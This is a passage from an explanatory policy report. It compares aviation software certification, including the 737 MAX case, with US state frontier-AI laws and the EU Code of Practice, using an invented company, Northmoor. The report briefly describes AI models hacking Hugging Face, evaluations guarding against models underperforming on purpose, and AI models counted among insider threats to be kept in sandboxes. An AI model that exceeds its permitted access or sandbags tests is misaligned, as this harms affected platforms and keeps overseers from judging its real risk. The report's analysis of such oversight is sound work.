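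The tests also become more thorough with each level. Take a program that sounds an alarm if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up. At level C, the tests must run every instruction at least once, and a single test in which the alarm sounds could do that. At level B, they must also cover the case where the alarm stays silent. At level A, they must show that each condition can affect the result by itself, which takes three tests: low with wheels up, low with wheels down, and high with wheels up. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests at level A, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

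Companies that want to use newer methods follow supplements to the code, which can add, change or remove objectives. One supplement lets them replace some testing with mathematical proof. The Orange Book required proof for its highest class, but aircraft makers can choose to use it where it saves them work.

### Legal standing

DO-178C is not law. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with the safety regulations. A company that chooses this route must follow it in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position. Under its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, a company using another method must show that the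 method makes the software equally safe, and EASA decides product by product. EU law on AI similarly allows "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

Few companies use this freedom, because authorities certify software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, as Rushby explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. A supplier with a cheaper method has to persuade an aircraft maker to risk the approval of the whole aircraft on it. Suppose an aircraft will earn its maker $500 million in profit a year, and the cheaper method would save $20 million. If the authority takes 15 days longer than usual to assess the method, and the profit from those days is lost for good, the delay cancels the saving.

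Sowa's law depends on delay hurting the official standard, but in aviation delay mostly hurts the newcomer. While a committee worked on version C from 2004 to 2011, manufacturers kept using version B.

### The Overarching Properties

In December 2015 the FAA invited specialists from industry and government to a workshop on reducing its many objectives for software, electronic hardware and whole systems to a small set. Within a year they had three, which they named the Overarching Properties. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019), a NASA document, defines them.

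For the wheels alarm, intent means that its written description is correct and complete, given what the pilots, the airline and the safety rules need. Correctness means that the program matches this description under all foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything else in the program, such as code left over from an older aircraft, has no unacceptable effect on safety. Under DO-178C, the company would show that it had met a fixed list of objectives for the alarm, while under the three properties it would write an argument, with evidence, that the alarm has all of them.

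The FAA presented the idea at a public workshop in Texas in September 2016, where, by Holloway's account, reactions ranged from anger to eagerness. The working group then spent much of 2017 and 2018 looking for criteria officials could use to judge whether a product had the properties. European trial projects found the criteria deficient, so the group published the properties without a method for evaluating products against them. A guide to writing the arguments followed in January 2022 (Wasson and Holloway, *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments*). Wasson worked for Joby Aviation, which was developing electric air taxis.

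Around 2017 the FAA aimed to recognise the properties as an acceptable means of compliance alongside DO-178C, but several foreign authorities had reservations, according to the consultancy Patmos' *Overarching Properties*. The FAA has not yet published a circular doing so. *From Skepticism to Understanding*, by Daw and Holloway, lists fourteen projects that have tried the properties on drones, aircraft subsystems and programming tools, five of them with AI. In one of the AI projects, a neural network estimated the health of an aircraft battery. The team could establish Innocuity but could not fully show Intent or Correctness, because its data did not represent real conditions well enough.

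*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls the properties too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance until somebody refines them. Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction is useful for new technologies, which have no agreed objectives yet, but they acknowledge that the company must then justify its objectives as well as its work. The three properties are easier to read than DO-178C's 71 objectives, but they leave much more to negotiate with the authority. For ordinary software, where everyone already accepts the objectives, DO-178C is the less risky choice. Holloway suggested that companies new to the properties could start by following an existing document such as DO-178C and presenting that as their process.

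Safety arguments written for a single product have also failed. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case, the written argument that it was safe to fly, was worthless. Rushby suggests that the people and skills that develop around a shared standard may offer better protection than one company's argument.

The working group never meant to abolish DO-178C. Holloway complained that people kept believing otherwise despite repeated denials, and described the properties as an additional route for those who wanted it.

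### Other attempts to simplify

In May 2020 RTCA and EUROCAE began work on a streamlined standard for drones and other lower-risk aircraft, which they expected to finish by autumn 2021 (RTCA, 2020). By June 2024 RTCA's committee was working only on a supplement to DO-178C about commercial and open-source software, according to its *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 240 Aviation Software Standards* (2024). The supplement would cover levels C and D first, and levels A and B by 2027. The FAA (2026) plans to update its circular to recognise a new supplement, so this work is adding to the code.

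EASA and the FAA have also looked for a way to admit standards from other industries, since EASA (2024) accepts that the detailed approach may keep new technologies out. A joint task force drew up twenty criteria for judging such standards and tried them on ISO 26262, which car makers use. It took the criteria largely from DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, so any rival that gets through will already resemble the code. EASA and FAA's *SW&AEH Task Force “Abstraction Layer” Report #3* (2024) describes the feasibility studies, pilot projects, and finally the new circular that a candidate would still need after being judged against the criteria.

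Pressure for faster approval continues. A bill before Congress in August 2026 would streamline the certification of electric air taxis and similar aircraft, according to *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026).

### The safety record

By 2014, 22 years after version B appeared, investigators had not attributed the loss of any passenger aircraft to software failure. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, called this record comforting and surprising, because there were no public experimental data on how well the code works. If nobody knows which parts matter, the industry could drop an important one by mistake.

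A clean record is also weaker evidence about very rare failures than it seems. If something has not happened in *n* hours, a common statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. If airliners flew, as a round number, a billion hours in those 22 years, the record would still be compatible with three software-caused losses per billion hours. Researchers cannot separate the effect of the code from that of duplicate computers, trained pilots and lessons from earlier accidents, because no comparable fleet of airliners has flown without the code.

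Software faults have endangered some flights. In August 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 suddenly pitched up after leaving Perth, because a software error had let a computer use a sensor that it had already recorded as faulty. The crew landed safely. In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 twice dived without warning off Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators found that the method its computers used to filter sensor readings could not handle one rare pattern of false data. The same design had flown more than 28 million hours without such a dive. The Qantas fault was in the design given to the programmers, which is where critics think DO-178C is weakest. Lynx, a software company, says the standard is thorough about checking that a program meets its requirements but gives little guidance on writing good requirements.

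### The Boeing 737 MAX

Requirements were also at fault in the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. The MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with a software function called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor to measure the angle at which the wing met the air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover.

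MCAS did what Boeing had specified, but there were mistakes in the specification and in the safety assessment behind it. Boeing rated an unintended activation as "major" in normal flight, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. Had Boeing rated it "catastrophic", the rules would not have allowed a single sensor failure to cause it. During development Boeing also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA engineers reviewing the aircraft did not know about the change.

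DO-178C starts from the safety assessment, so stricter testing would only have confirmed that MCAS worked as specified. The Overarching Properties might not have helped either. One of them, Intent, covers this kind of mistake in principle, but Holloway lists two assumptions that a company need not justify. The first is that the people involved know enough to say what behaviour they want, and the second is that safety assessment lies outside the properties.

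One ordinary software defect did get through. Boeing had intended every MAX to warn its pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional display. Boeing's engineers noticed the defect in 2017, and the company postponed the fix to a later update.

The FAA had also left much of the checking to Boeing. It has never had enough staff to examine every part of an aircraft, so it authorises private engineers to check compliance and supervises them. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* describes three tiers, in which manufacturers produce the evidence, accredited evaluators check it, and the authority oversees the evaluators. At Boeing, the evaluators were the company's own employees. By the time the FAA approved the MAX in March 2017, it had delegated most of the certification plans to them. An international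 panel of regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made the system's full effect hard to see.

Delegation alone cannot explain the crashes, since the FAA had relied on it for decades while flying became much safer. The danger lay in letting Boeing judge how serious a failure would be, because all the later checks depended on that judgement. DO-178 remained in force and was not weakened, but Boeing made the judgement one step before the code applied. In December 2020 Congress told the FAA to validate a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating findings on critical systems. The EU's AI Code is open to the same problem, because the company that builds a model also judges whether its risks are acceptable.

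### Why the code survived

The requirement for approval before sale was probably the main reason DO-178C kept its place, because the code is little used where the law does not require approval. American companies can fly drones weighing less than 55 pounds without certifying them as airworthy, and many use open-source autopilots, such as PX4 and ArduPilot, that were not developed to DO-178C. For aircraft between small drones and airliners, makers have been working with authorities on alternatives, but high-risk flights will probably still need the full code, according to *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020). An airline cannot waive the approval of an airliner, whereas US agencies could waive the OSI purchasing rule and buyers could ignore Orange Book ratings. Frontier AI models do not need an authority's approval before release,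 even under the EU Code.

People who have to follow the code also write it. In 2024 the chairs of the software committee came from Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, and Belcan, an engineering firm, and an FAA official took part. The committee that approves RTCA's documents includes people from Boeing, Honeywell, Garmin, the pilots' union and the FAA (RTCA, *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary*, 2026). Version C's drafters had decided not to make compliance harder, and practitioners are unlikely to demand tests that nobody can perform. They can also be slow. RTCA published 18 of the 27 documents it had planned for 2025. Established companies that have already paid to learn the code also have little reason to make it cheaper for new ones.

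Long product lives also help DO-178 keep its place. The 737 first flew in 1967, and Boeing still builds it. The FAA's circular allows manufacturers, under certain conditions, to reuse software approved under earlier versions of DO-178, so a company that changed methods would have to maintain two kinds of evidence for decades. Frontier AI companies replace their models within months and have much less invested in any one way of documenting them.

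After a crash, families can sue the airline, the aircraft maker and the suppliers, and these companies can make claims against one another. Each therefore wants proof that the others worked to a standard a court will recognise. A supplier with a private method would have to defend the method as well as the product. The sums can be large. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge over the 737 MAX, including $1.77 billion in compensation for its airline customers.

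## US state laws: how a demanding bill gave way to lighter ones

No American law makes AI companies wait for official approval, as aircraft makers must. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The three later state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, rely mainly on safety policies that companies write themselves.

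### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million worth of computing. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer would have had to meet several requirements before training began. It would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it.

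Under the bill, the developer had to assess before release whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. It had to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat its tests, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, each developer would also have needed a yearly independent audit and a yearly compliance statement signed by a senior executive. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to be able to cut off a customer's training run, among other duties.

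A violation that caused harm or an imminent danger to the public could have brought a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the maximum fines would have been $50 million and $150 million.

SB 1047 therefore already relied on a protocol that the company wrote. But it also held the company to a standard set by the state, which was reasonable care against unreasonable risk. In judging that care, a court could have compared the protocol with those of rivals with similarly powerful models. A company that matched its rivals could still have lost, because the bill made such comparisons relevant but not conclusive.

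In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which might reassure the public while smaller, specialised ones became just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict rules to even the basic uses of a large model. He then asked a working group of experts for an evidence-based policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

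SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, does little to address his objection about small models. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and reserves most duties for the largest companies. It differs mainly in demanding less, which suggests that how much the bills demanded mattered more to their fates than which models and companies they covered.

### SB 53: a company's own promises, with fines

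SB 53, also Wiener's bill, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. It must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside testers, and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The statute, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets no thresholds of its own and no minimum quality for the safeguards. The legislature explained that the major developers already published such frameworks as industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

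Suppose that Northmoor, the invented company from earlier sections, promises outside testers ten days with any model that crosses its biological-weapons threshold, then gives them four. California's attorney general would only have to show that Northmoor broke its promise, not that the model was dangerous or that four days were too few. That would be much easier than making a case under SB 1047, where experts would have argued over how much care was reasonable.

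The approach depends on how the company words its promises. If Northmoor had offered outside testing only "where appropriate", it would be hard to show that it had broken its promise. It could also cut the ten days to four before testing began. A company has 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons, so the public might not learn of the change until after the model had gone on sale.

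The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small for these companies, at 0.2 per cent of the $500 million revenue threshold for the full duties. If six more days of testing would have cost Northmoor $5 million in delayed sales, paying one fine would be cheaper than keeping the promise, although fines for several violations would add up.

Other parts of the law may have more effect. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether they are following their frameworks, unless those statements were reasonable and made in good faith. With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. Developers may not retaliate against employees who manage these risks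 for reporting dangers or violations.

The bill had been stronger two months before it passed. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give auditors time to build the necessary skills. By September, legislators had removed the audits and made other cuts to answer opponents' concerns. They lowered the top fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and let companies report the risks of internal use to the state in confidence instead of publishing them.

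In the July version, losing control of a model counted as a reportable incident if it caused death, injury or damage to property. The final law made another cut by removing damage to property from that list. This mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The public learned of the hack only because OpenAI chose to reveal it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

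The July 2025 wording might have covered the hack if it had damaged property. SB 1047 might have covered it too, because it included cases where a model acted on its own, without a user's request, and this increased the risk of critical harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to report under SB 1047. Pho reported that Wiener called the gap in SB 53 a mistake.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. She complained that the draft's obligations were broad and not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The version she signed in March 2026 closely follows California's law (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California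 Makeover*, 2026). Legislators had removed a duty to withhold high-risk models. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

New York also dropped its requirement for outside audits, though accounts differ on when. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places the requirement in the bill as introduced, while other accounts suggest it survived until the later negotiations. The final law still goes further than California's in some respects. Companies must write more detailed frameworks, and the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules, so it could make the requirements stricter without a new law. California's legislators had removed even a narrow rule-making power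 from their bill.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Trade groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, argued that this was premature because there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or agreed safety standards. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The legislature sent the bill to the governor on 26 June, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, so the hack cannot explain why the audit requirement succeeded in Illinois.

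The table compares the vetoed bill with the three laws. In an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, all three laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | California | California | New York | Illinois |
| Status | Vetoed, September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 |
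| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | Similar to SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million |

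### What the Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois auditor must check whether the company wrote and published a framework, followed it, and published the required report with each new model. The auditor also examines the company's internal controls and explains any material departures from the rules. Auditors cannot have a financial interest in the company, and their fee cannot depend on what they find. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

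As METR points out, the statute does not require the auditor to judge whether a model is safe. Suppose Northmoor's framework requires extra safeguards for a model that scores above 80 per cent on a virology test, and N3 scores 75. The auditor can confirm that Northmoor ran the test, recorded the score correctly and followed the framework. The audit does not cover whether 80 per cent is a sensible limit or whether the test measures danger at all.

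SB 1047 described its audit in almost the same words, as a check of compliance with "the requirements of this section". But that section, unlike the Illinois one, included a ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, so the auditor would have had to form a view of the risk.

Checking only procedure is also more practical. Experts do not agree on how to measure whether a model is safe, so an auditor asked to certify safety would have no accepted test to apply. The trade groups cited this lack of standards to argue against any audit, but it is a weaker argument against auditing whether a company kept its promises. An auditor can find out whether a company skipped a test it had promised to run without knowing how to measure safety.

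The NYU centre considers the companies' frameworks the main weakness. Some contain statements that no company can break, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". A company with a vague framework could pass its audit more easily than one that broke a precise promise. Illinois's audits could therefore reward vagueness, unless officials or customers object to it.

Even so, the audit fills a gap in California's approach. Without an audit, California's attorney general has to learn about a broken promise from employees, journalists or the company itself.

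### The comparison of nine frameworks

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington research institute CSIS, compared the four measures in the table with five other texts: bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, the EU Code's safety chapter, the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and Anthropic's proposal for legislators. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce the risks of their models. The texts differ more on which models and harms they cover, and the EU chapter covers the most.

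CSIS concluded that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies were already doing became law. SB 1047 required a shutdown capability, but none of the later state bills did. CSIS also suspects a "lock-in effect", because New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards California's final text once it was settled.

The pattern rests on few cases, and they are not independent, since legislators copied one another and heard from largely the same companies and campaigners. Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047, and a governor with different views could have made it law. Illinois kept the audit requirement that California had dropped less than a year earlier.

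The lock-in is easier to explain. Safety rules give companies little reason to match one another, but a company that must obey several states has good reason to want the same rules in each. If New York requires what California requires, the company can use one framework for both with small additions. Legislators therefore face something like a network effect, which favours the state that acts first. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a national compliance standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere. Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026).

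In Sowa's examples, the official system had reached its users before a simpler one displaced it. SB 1047 was vetoed and never took effect, so it has no results to compare with those of the lighter laws.

### Complaints and a lawsuit

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore California law, in how it launched the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" risk category for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026), which covers models that could help people do serious damage through cyberattacks.

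Because of SB 53, a watchdog group can now ask the attorney general to seek a fine. The Midas Project's claim remains an allegation, and proving it would depend on exactly what OpenAI's framework required for a model in that category.

A larger case began on 15 November 2026, when the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its cybersecurity incidents. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its incident rules did not cover the Hugging Face hack, so the lawsuit is poor evidence that the law's central mechanism works. A fine for breaking a published framework would be much better evidence.

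### Industry's rules or enforceable promises

Critics can read this history as the industry writing its own rules. Companies chose what went into the frameworks before any legislature did, and the cuts to SB 53 and RAISE followed industry pressure. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying had weakened the California law and that legislators had traded away safety and liability provisions. Under the resulting law, a company can still decide how much risk is acceptable.

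Supporters can answer that the laws turned voluntary promises into legal duties. A company can now be fined for breaking its word, which matters because only Anthropic did relatively well at keeping the Seoul commitments in a tracker cited by CSIS. The laws also apply to companies that would have preferred to publish nothing.

Companies disagreed about SB 53, which complicates the critics' account. Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups opposed it. OpenAI lobbied against it in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face hack, it asked California to strengthen the law. An expert told Fortune that a stricter law could also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. That concern applies mostly to other large companies, since smaller ones are exempt from most of the duties.

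Both readings are right about part of the law, since the states added penalties to content that industry supplied. The critics have the better case on how much protection this gives, because a company can lower its own standard and still comply. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because of the model's ability to find security flaws. CSIS notes that no authority could have forced that decision. Under SB 53, a company could release a similar model if its own framework allowed it.

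By the definitions used for AI codes, California absorbed the company framework but added little to it. That addition is still useful because legislators can later add requirements to an existing duty, as Illinois did with its audit. In November 2026, a California state report recommended baseline standards that would go further by limiting what companies may write in their frameworks.

### The federal government and the states

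Since early 2025 the Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the summer of 2025 and dropped it. In December 2025 an executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a court can strike the law down or Congress can override it by statute (preemption). The order did not stop states from legislating. Hochul signed RAISE the same month, and Illinois passed its law seven months later. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override existing and future state rules.

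Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 complicated this policy. The model could reportedly find thousands of software flaws in major operating systems on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order under which companies would release such models only after proving them safe. The order the president issued in June is voluntary and lets participating companies give the government access to models before release, in addition to existing testing agreements. But the government was willing to use compulsion where it saw a threat to national security. In June it also used export controls to bar non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

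On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal bill called the Great American AI Act. It relies on company frameworks and public reports, as the state laws do, and adds independent organisations to verify companies' practices. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years. Such a law would extend the frameworks to the whole country but, depending on its wording, could stop states from setting the minimum standards that the frameworks lack.

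Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, but they will need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each house, to pass a law. A compromise would probably have to combine the preemption that the administration wants with federal duties for developers, as the Obernolte and Trahan draft does. Until Congress enacts a law that preempts them, the state laws stand unless a court intervenes.

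## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The American state laws hold a company to a framework that it writes itself. The EU's Code of Practice also starts from a company framework, but its Safety and Security chapter specifies what the company must test, when it must bring in outsiders and when it must hold a model back. This chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The Code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are meant for developers of general-purpose models of any size.

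### Eleven months of drafting

The AI Act states these companies' duties in broad terms. European standards bodies would normally supply the detail, but they take years, and the duties were due to apply in August 2025. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) says the Commission wanted a code to serve until the standards were ready. Prović works for the AI Office, which organised the drafting and now enforces the result.

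Thirteen independent experts led the work on the three chapters, and more than 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments commented on four drafts. Campos (2025) reports in *The EU Code of Practice* that nine of the experts were responsible for the safety chapter and that there were more than ten workshops with model developers. Campos heads SaferAI, which advises governments on AI risk and rates companies' frameworks.

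The experts tried to shorten the text as they drafted it. When they presented the third draft in March 2025, they said they had focused on streamlining and simplifying it (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The OSI committees, by contrast, had settled their disputes by adding options.

Companies still got some of what they wanted. The first three drafts protected whistleblowers, but the fourth and last did not. Campos suspects, but is not sure, that one of the largest companies pushed for the cut. The final text lists not retaliating against staff as one example of a healthy "risk culture" and otherwise relies on an EU directive, which Prović thinks would probably not protect employees in the United States.

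Other pressure failed to stop the Code or delay the duties. Henry Papadatos, a colleague of Campos at SaferAI, writes in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that 46 chief executives asked for a two-year pause on the duties in July 2025 and that the US government also objected to the Code. The Commission published the final text on 10 July, and the duties began to apply on time three weeks later.

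### The Code's place in the AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act gives developers of models with systemic risk four duties. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models and the computers they run on from attack.

Companies can follow the Code to show compliance with the Act, but only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard on the same duties. A company that follows the standard would then have a legal presumption of conformity, which the Code does not give. The Act therefore provides for the Code's replacement, though by a more formal document rather than a simpler one. European AI standards are running late, so the Code may be needed for longer than the legislators intended.

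A company can also decline both and show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses. Manufacturers have a similar choice under DO-178C, the aircraft software code, but few choose an alternative because the authority has to approve the aircraft before anyone can buy it. Prović expects AI developers who choose their own method to face closer scrutiny. But they can release the model first and argue about the method afterwards, so doing so is much less of a burden for them than for an aircraft manufacturer.

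Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). This later deadline applies to all three models that the drafters named as typical of the ones they had in mind.

### One model under the safety chapter

Northmoor, the invented Californian company, plans to release its model N3 on 1 March 2027. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out in full what the company has to do by then, which matters more than the dates it has to meet.

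Northmoor's framework must define measurable capability tiers for each of the four named risks (weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and manipulation). At least one tier must lie beyond what N3 can do. The framework must describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when a future model will reach the next one. Northmoor has to reassess the framework every 12 months, and sooner after a serious incident or a near miss.

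**Risk identification and estimates.** Northmoor must look for risks beyond the four and write scenarios, or plausible paths to harm, for each. One might describe a small group that uses N3 to work out why its attempts to grow a virus keep failing. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, in words such as "moderate" or in figures. Campos imagines, for example, a company putting the odds that someone will misuse its model to kill more than a thousand people at between 1 and 10 per cent. Some companies have probably made such estimates privately, but none has published them, and Campos expects the AI Office to see them but not the public.

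**Evaluation.** Northmoor's testers must get as much out of N3 as the attackers in the scenarios could, and guard against the model underperforming on purpose. They need a version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power, and time to design, run and analyse the tests. The chapter gives 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks. So a company that allowed ten would breach the Code only if the AI Office concluded that ten were too few.

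**Outside evaluators.** Independent evaluators who do not depend on Northmoor financially must also test N3. Northmoor can do without them if N3 is no more dangerous than a model that has already been through the process, or if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. If it found nobody, it must count the missing test as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Few people have the necessary skills, so a company that wanted to avoid outside testing could abuse this second exception.

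**Acceptance.** Northmoor may release N3 only if it finds the risks acceptable with a safety margin. In the earlier example, N3 scores 75 per cent on a virology test and would need extra safeguards above 80. The Code requires Northmoor to allow for tests that underestimate a model. If outsiders have scored up to eight points higher with its earlier models than its own testers did, N3's true score might be 83, and Northmoor would have to add the safeguards and assess the risk again. But the chapter requires only an "appropriate" margin, so a company that chose three points could release N3 without the extra safeguards.

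Northmoor must set a security goal that states which attackers it can keep out, including criminals and insiders. The glossary describes the criminals as about as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access. Insiders include disgruntled employees and AI models themselves. The chapter lists measures such as strong encryption, a register of every copy of the model, and sandboxes, closed environments that keep a model from reaching other systems. A company can substitute other measures that do the same job. Campos thought in 2025 that meeting the goal would be hard for many companies and might take them beyond mid-2026. A model weaker than one that anyone can already download is exempt.

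With the model report, the AI Office receives at least five random samples from each relevant test. Suppose that N3 refused a tenth of the tasks in one test and the scoring script counted each refusal as a failure, making N3 look less dangerous than it is. Five samples would have only a 41 per cent chance of including a refusal. The AI Office may ask for more, and 30 samples would raise the chance to 96 per cent. This check works only if Northmoor draws the samples honestly. When an audience member asked about that, Campos conceded that nobody can put a camera in the room, but thought that large companies break the law less often than people expect.

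**After release.** As long as N3 is among its most capable models, Northmoor must normally update the report every six months. It must give enough independent researchers free access to N3, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and cannot hold up their findings for more than 30 business days except in rare cases. If N3 is involved in a serious incident, the first report is due within

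- two days if the incident badly disrupts critical infrastructure,
- five days if it involves a major breach of computer security,
- ten days if someone dies,
- 15 days if it does serious damage to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment.

Updates follow every four weeks until Northmoor has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The Code's requirements are lighter for smaller versions of a model. If Northmoor later sells a cheaper N3 Mini that scores no higher than N3 on the relevant benchmarks and has similar safeguards, it can rely on much of the work it did for N3.

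### Compared with the state laws

The table marks what the California, New York and Illinois laws require of the same release.

| Duty under the Code | State laws |
|---|---|
| Write a framework and keep it up to date | Required |
| Assess large-scale manipulation | **Missing** |
| Write risk scenarios and estimate probability and severity | **Missing** |
| Set measurable tiers in advance | The framework must describe thresholds, which the company words as it likes |
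| Apply a safety margin | **Missing** |
| Hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable | **Missing** |
| Have outside evaluators test the model | **Missing** (Illinois auditors check procedure, from 2028) |
| Keep out a stated class of attacker | **Missing** (the company describes its own security) |
| Give the regulator a full report with test samples | **Missing** (the company publishes a summary) |
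| Give independent researchers free access after release | **Missing** |
| Report serious incidents | Required, mostly faster, but for fewer kinds of incident |

Unlike the Code, California's law protects employees who report dangers, and Illinois's will require audits. Both states require companies to publish their frameworks, while companies that sign the Code publish a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk. The public can therefore learn more about a company's promises under California's law, but officials learn far more under the Code.

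The Code's incident rule also covers more than SB 53's, which did not apply to OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face. The Code lists cyberattacks among the breaches that companies must report within five days, even if no one is hurt.

### Who signed and who did not

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Several other signatories, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are so far from the frontier of AI development that the safety chapter does not yet affect them. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the best-known Chinese developers, are not on the list.

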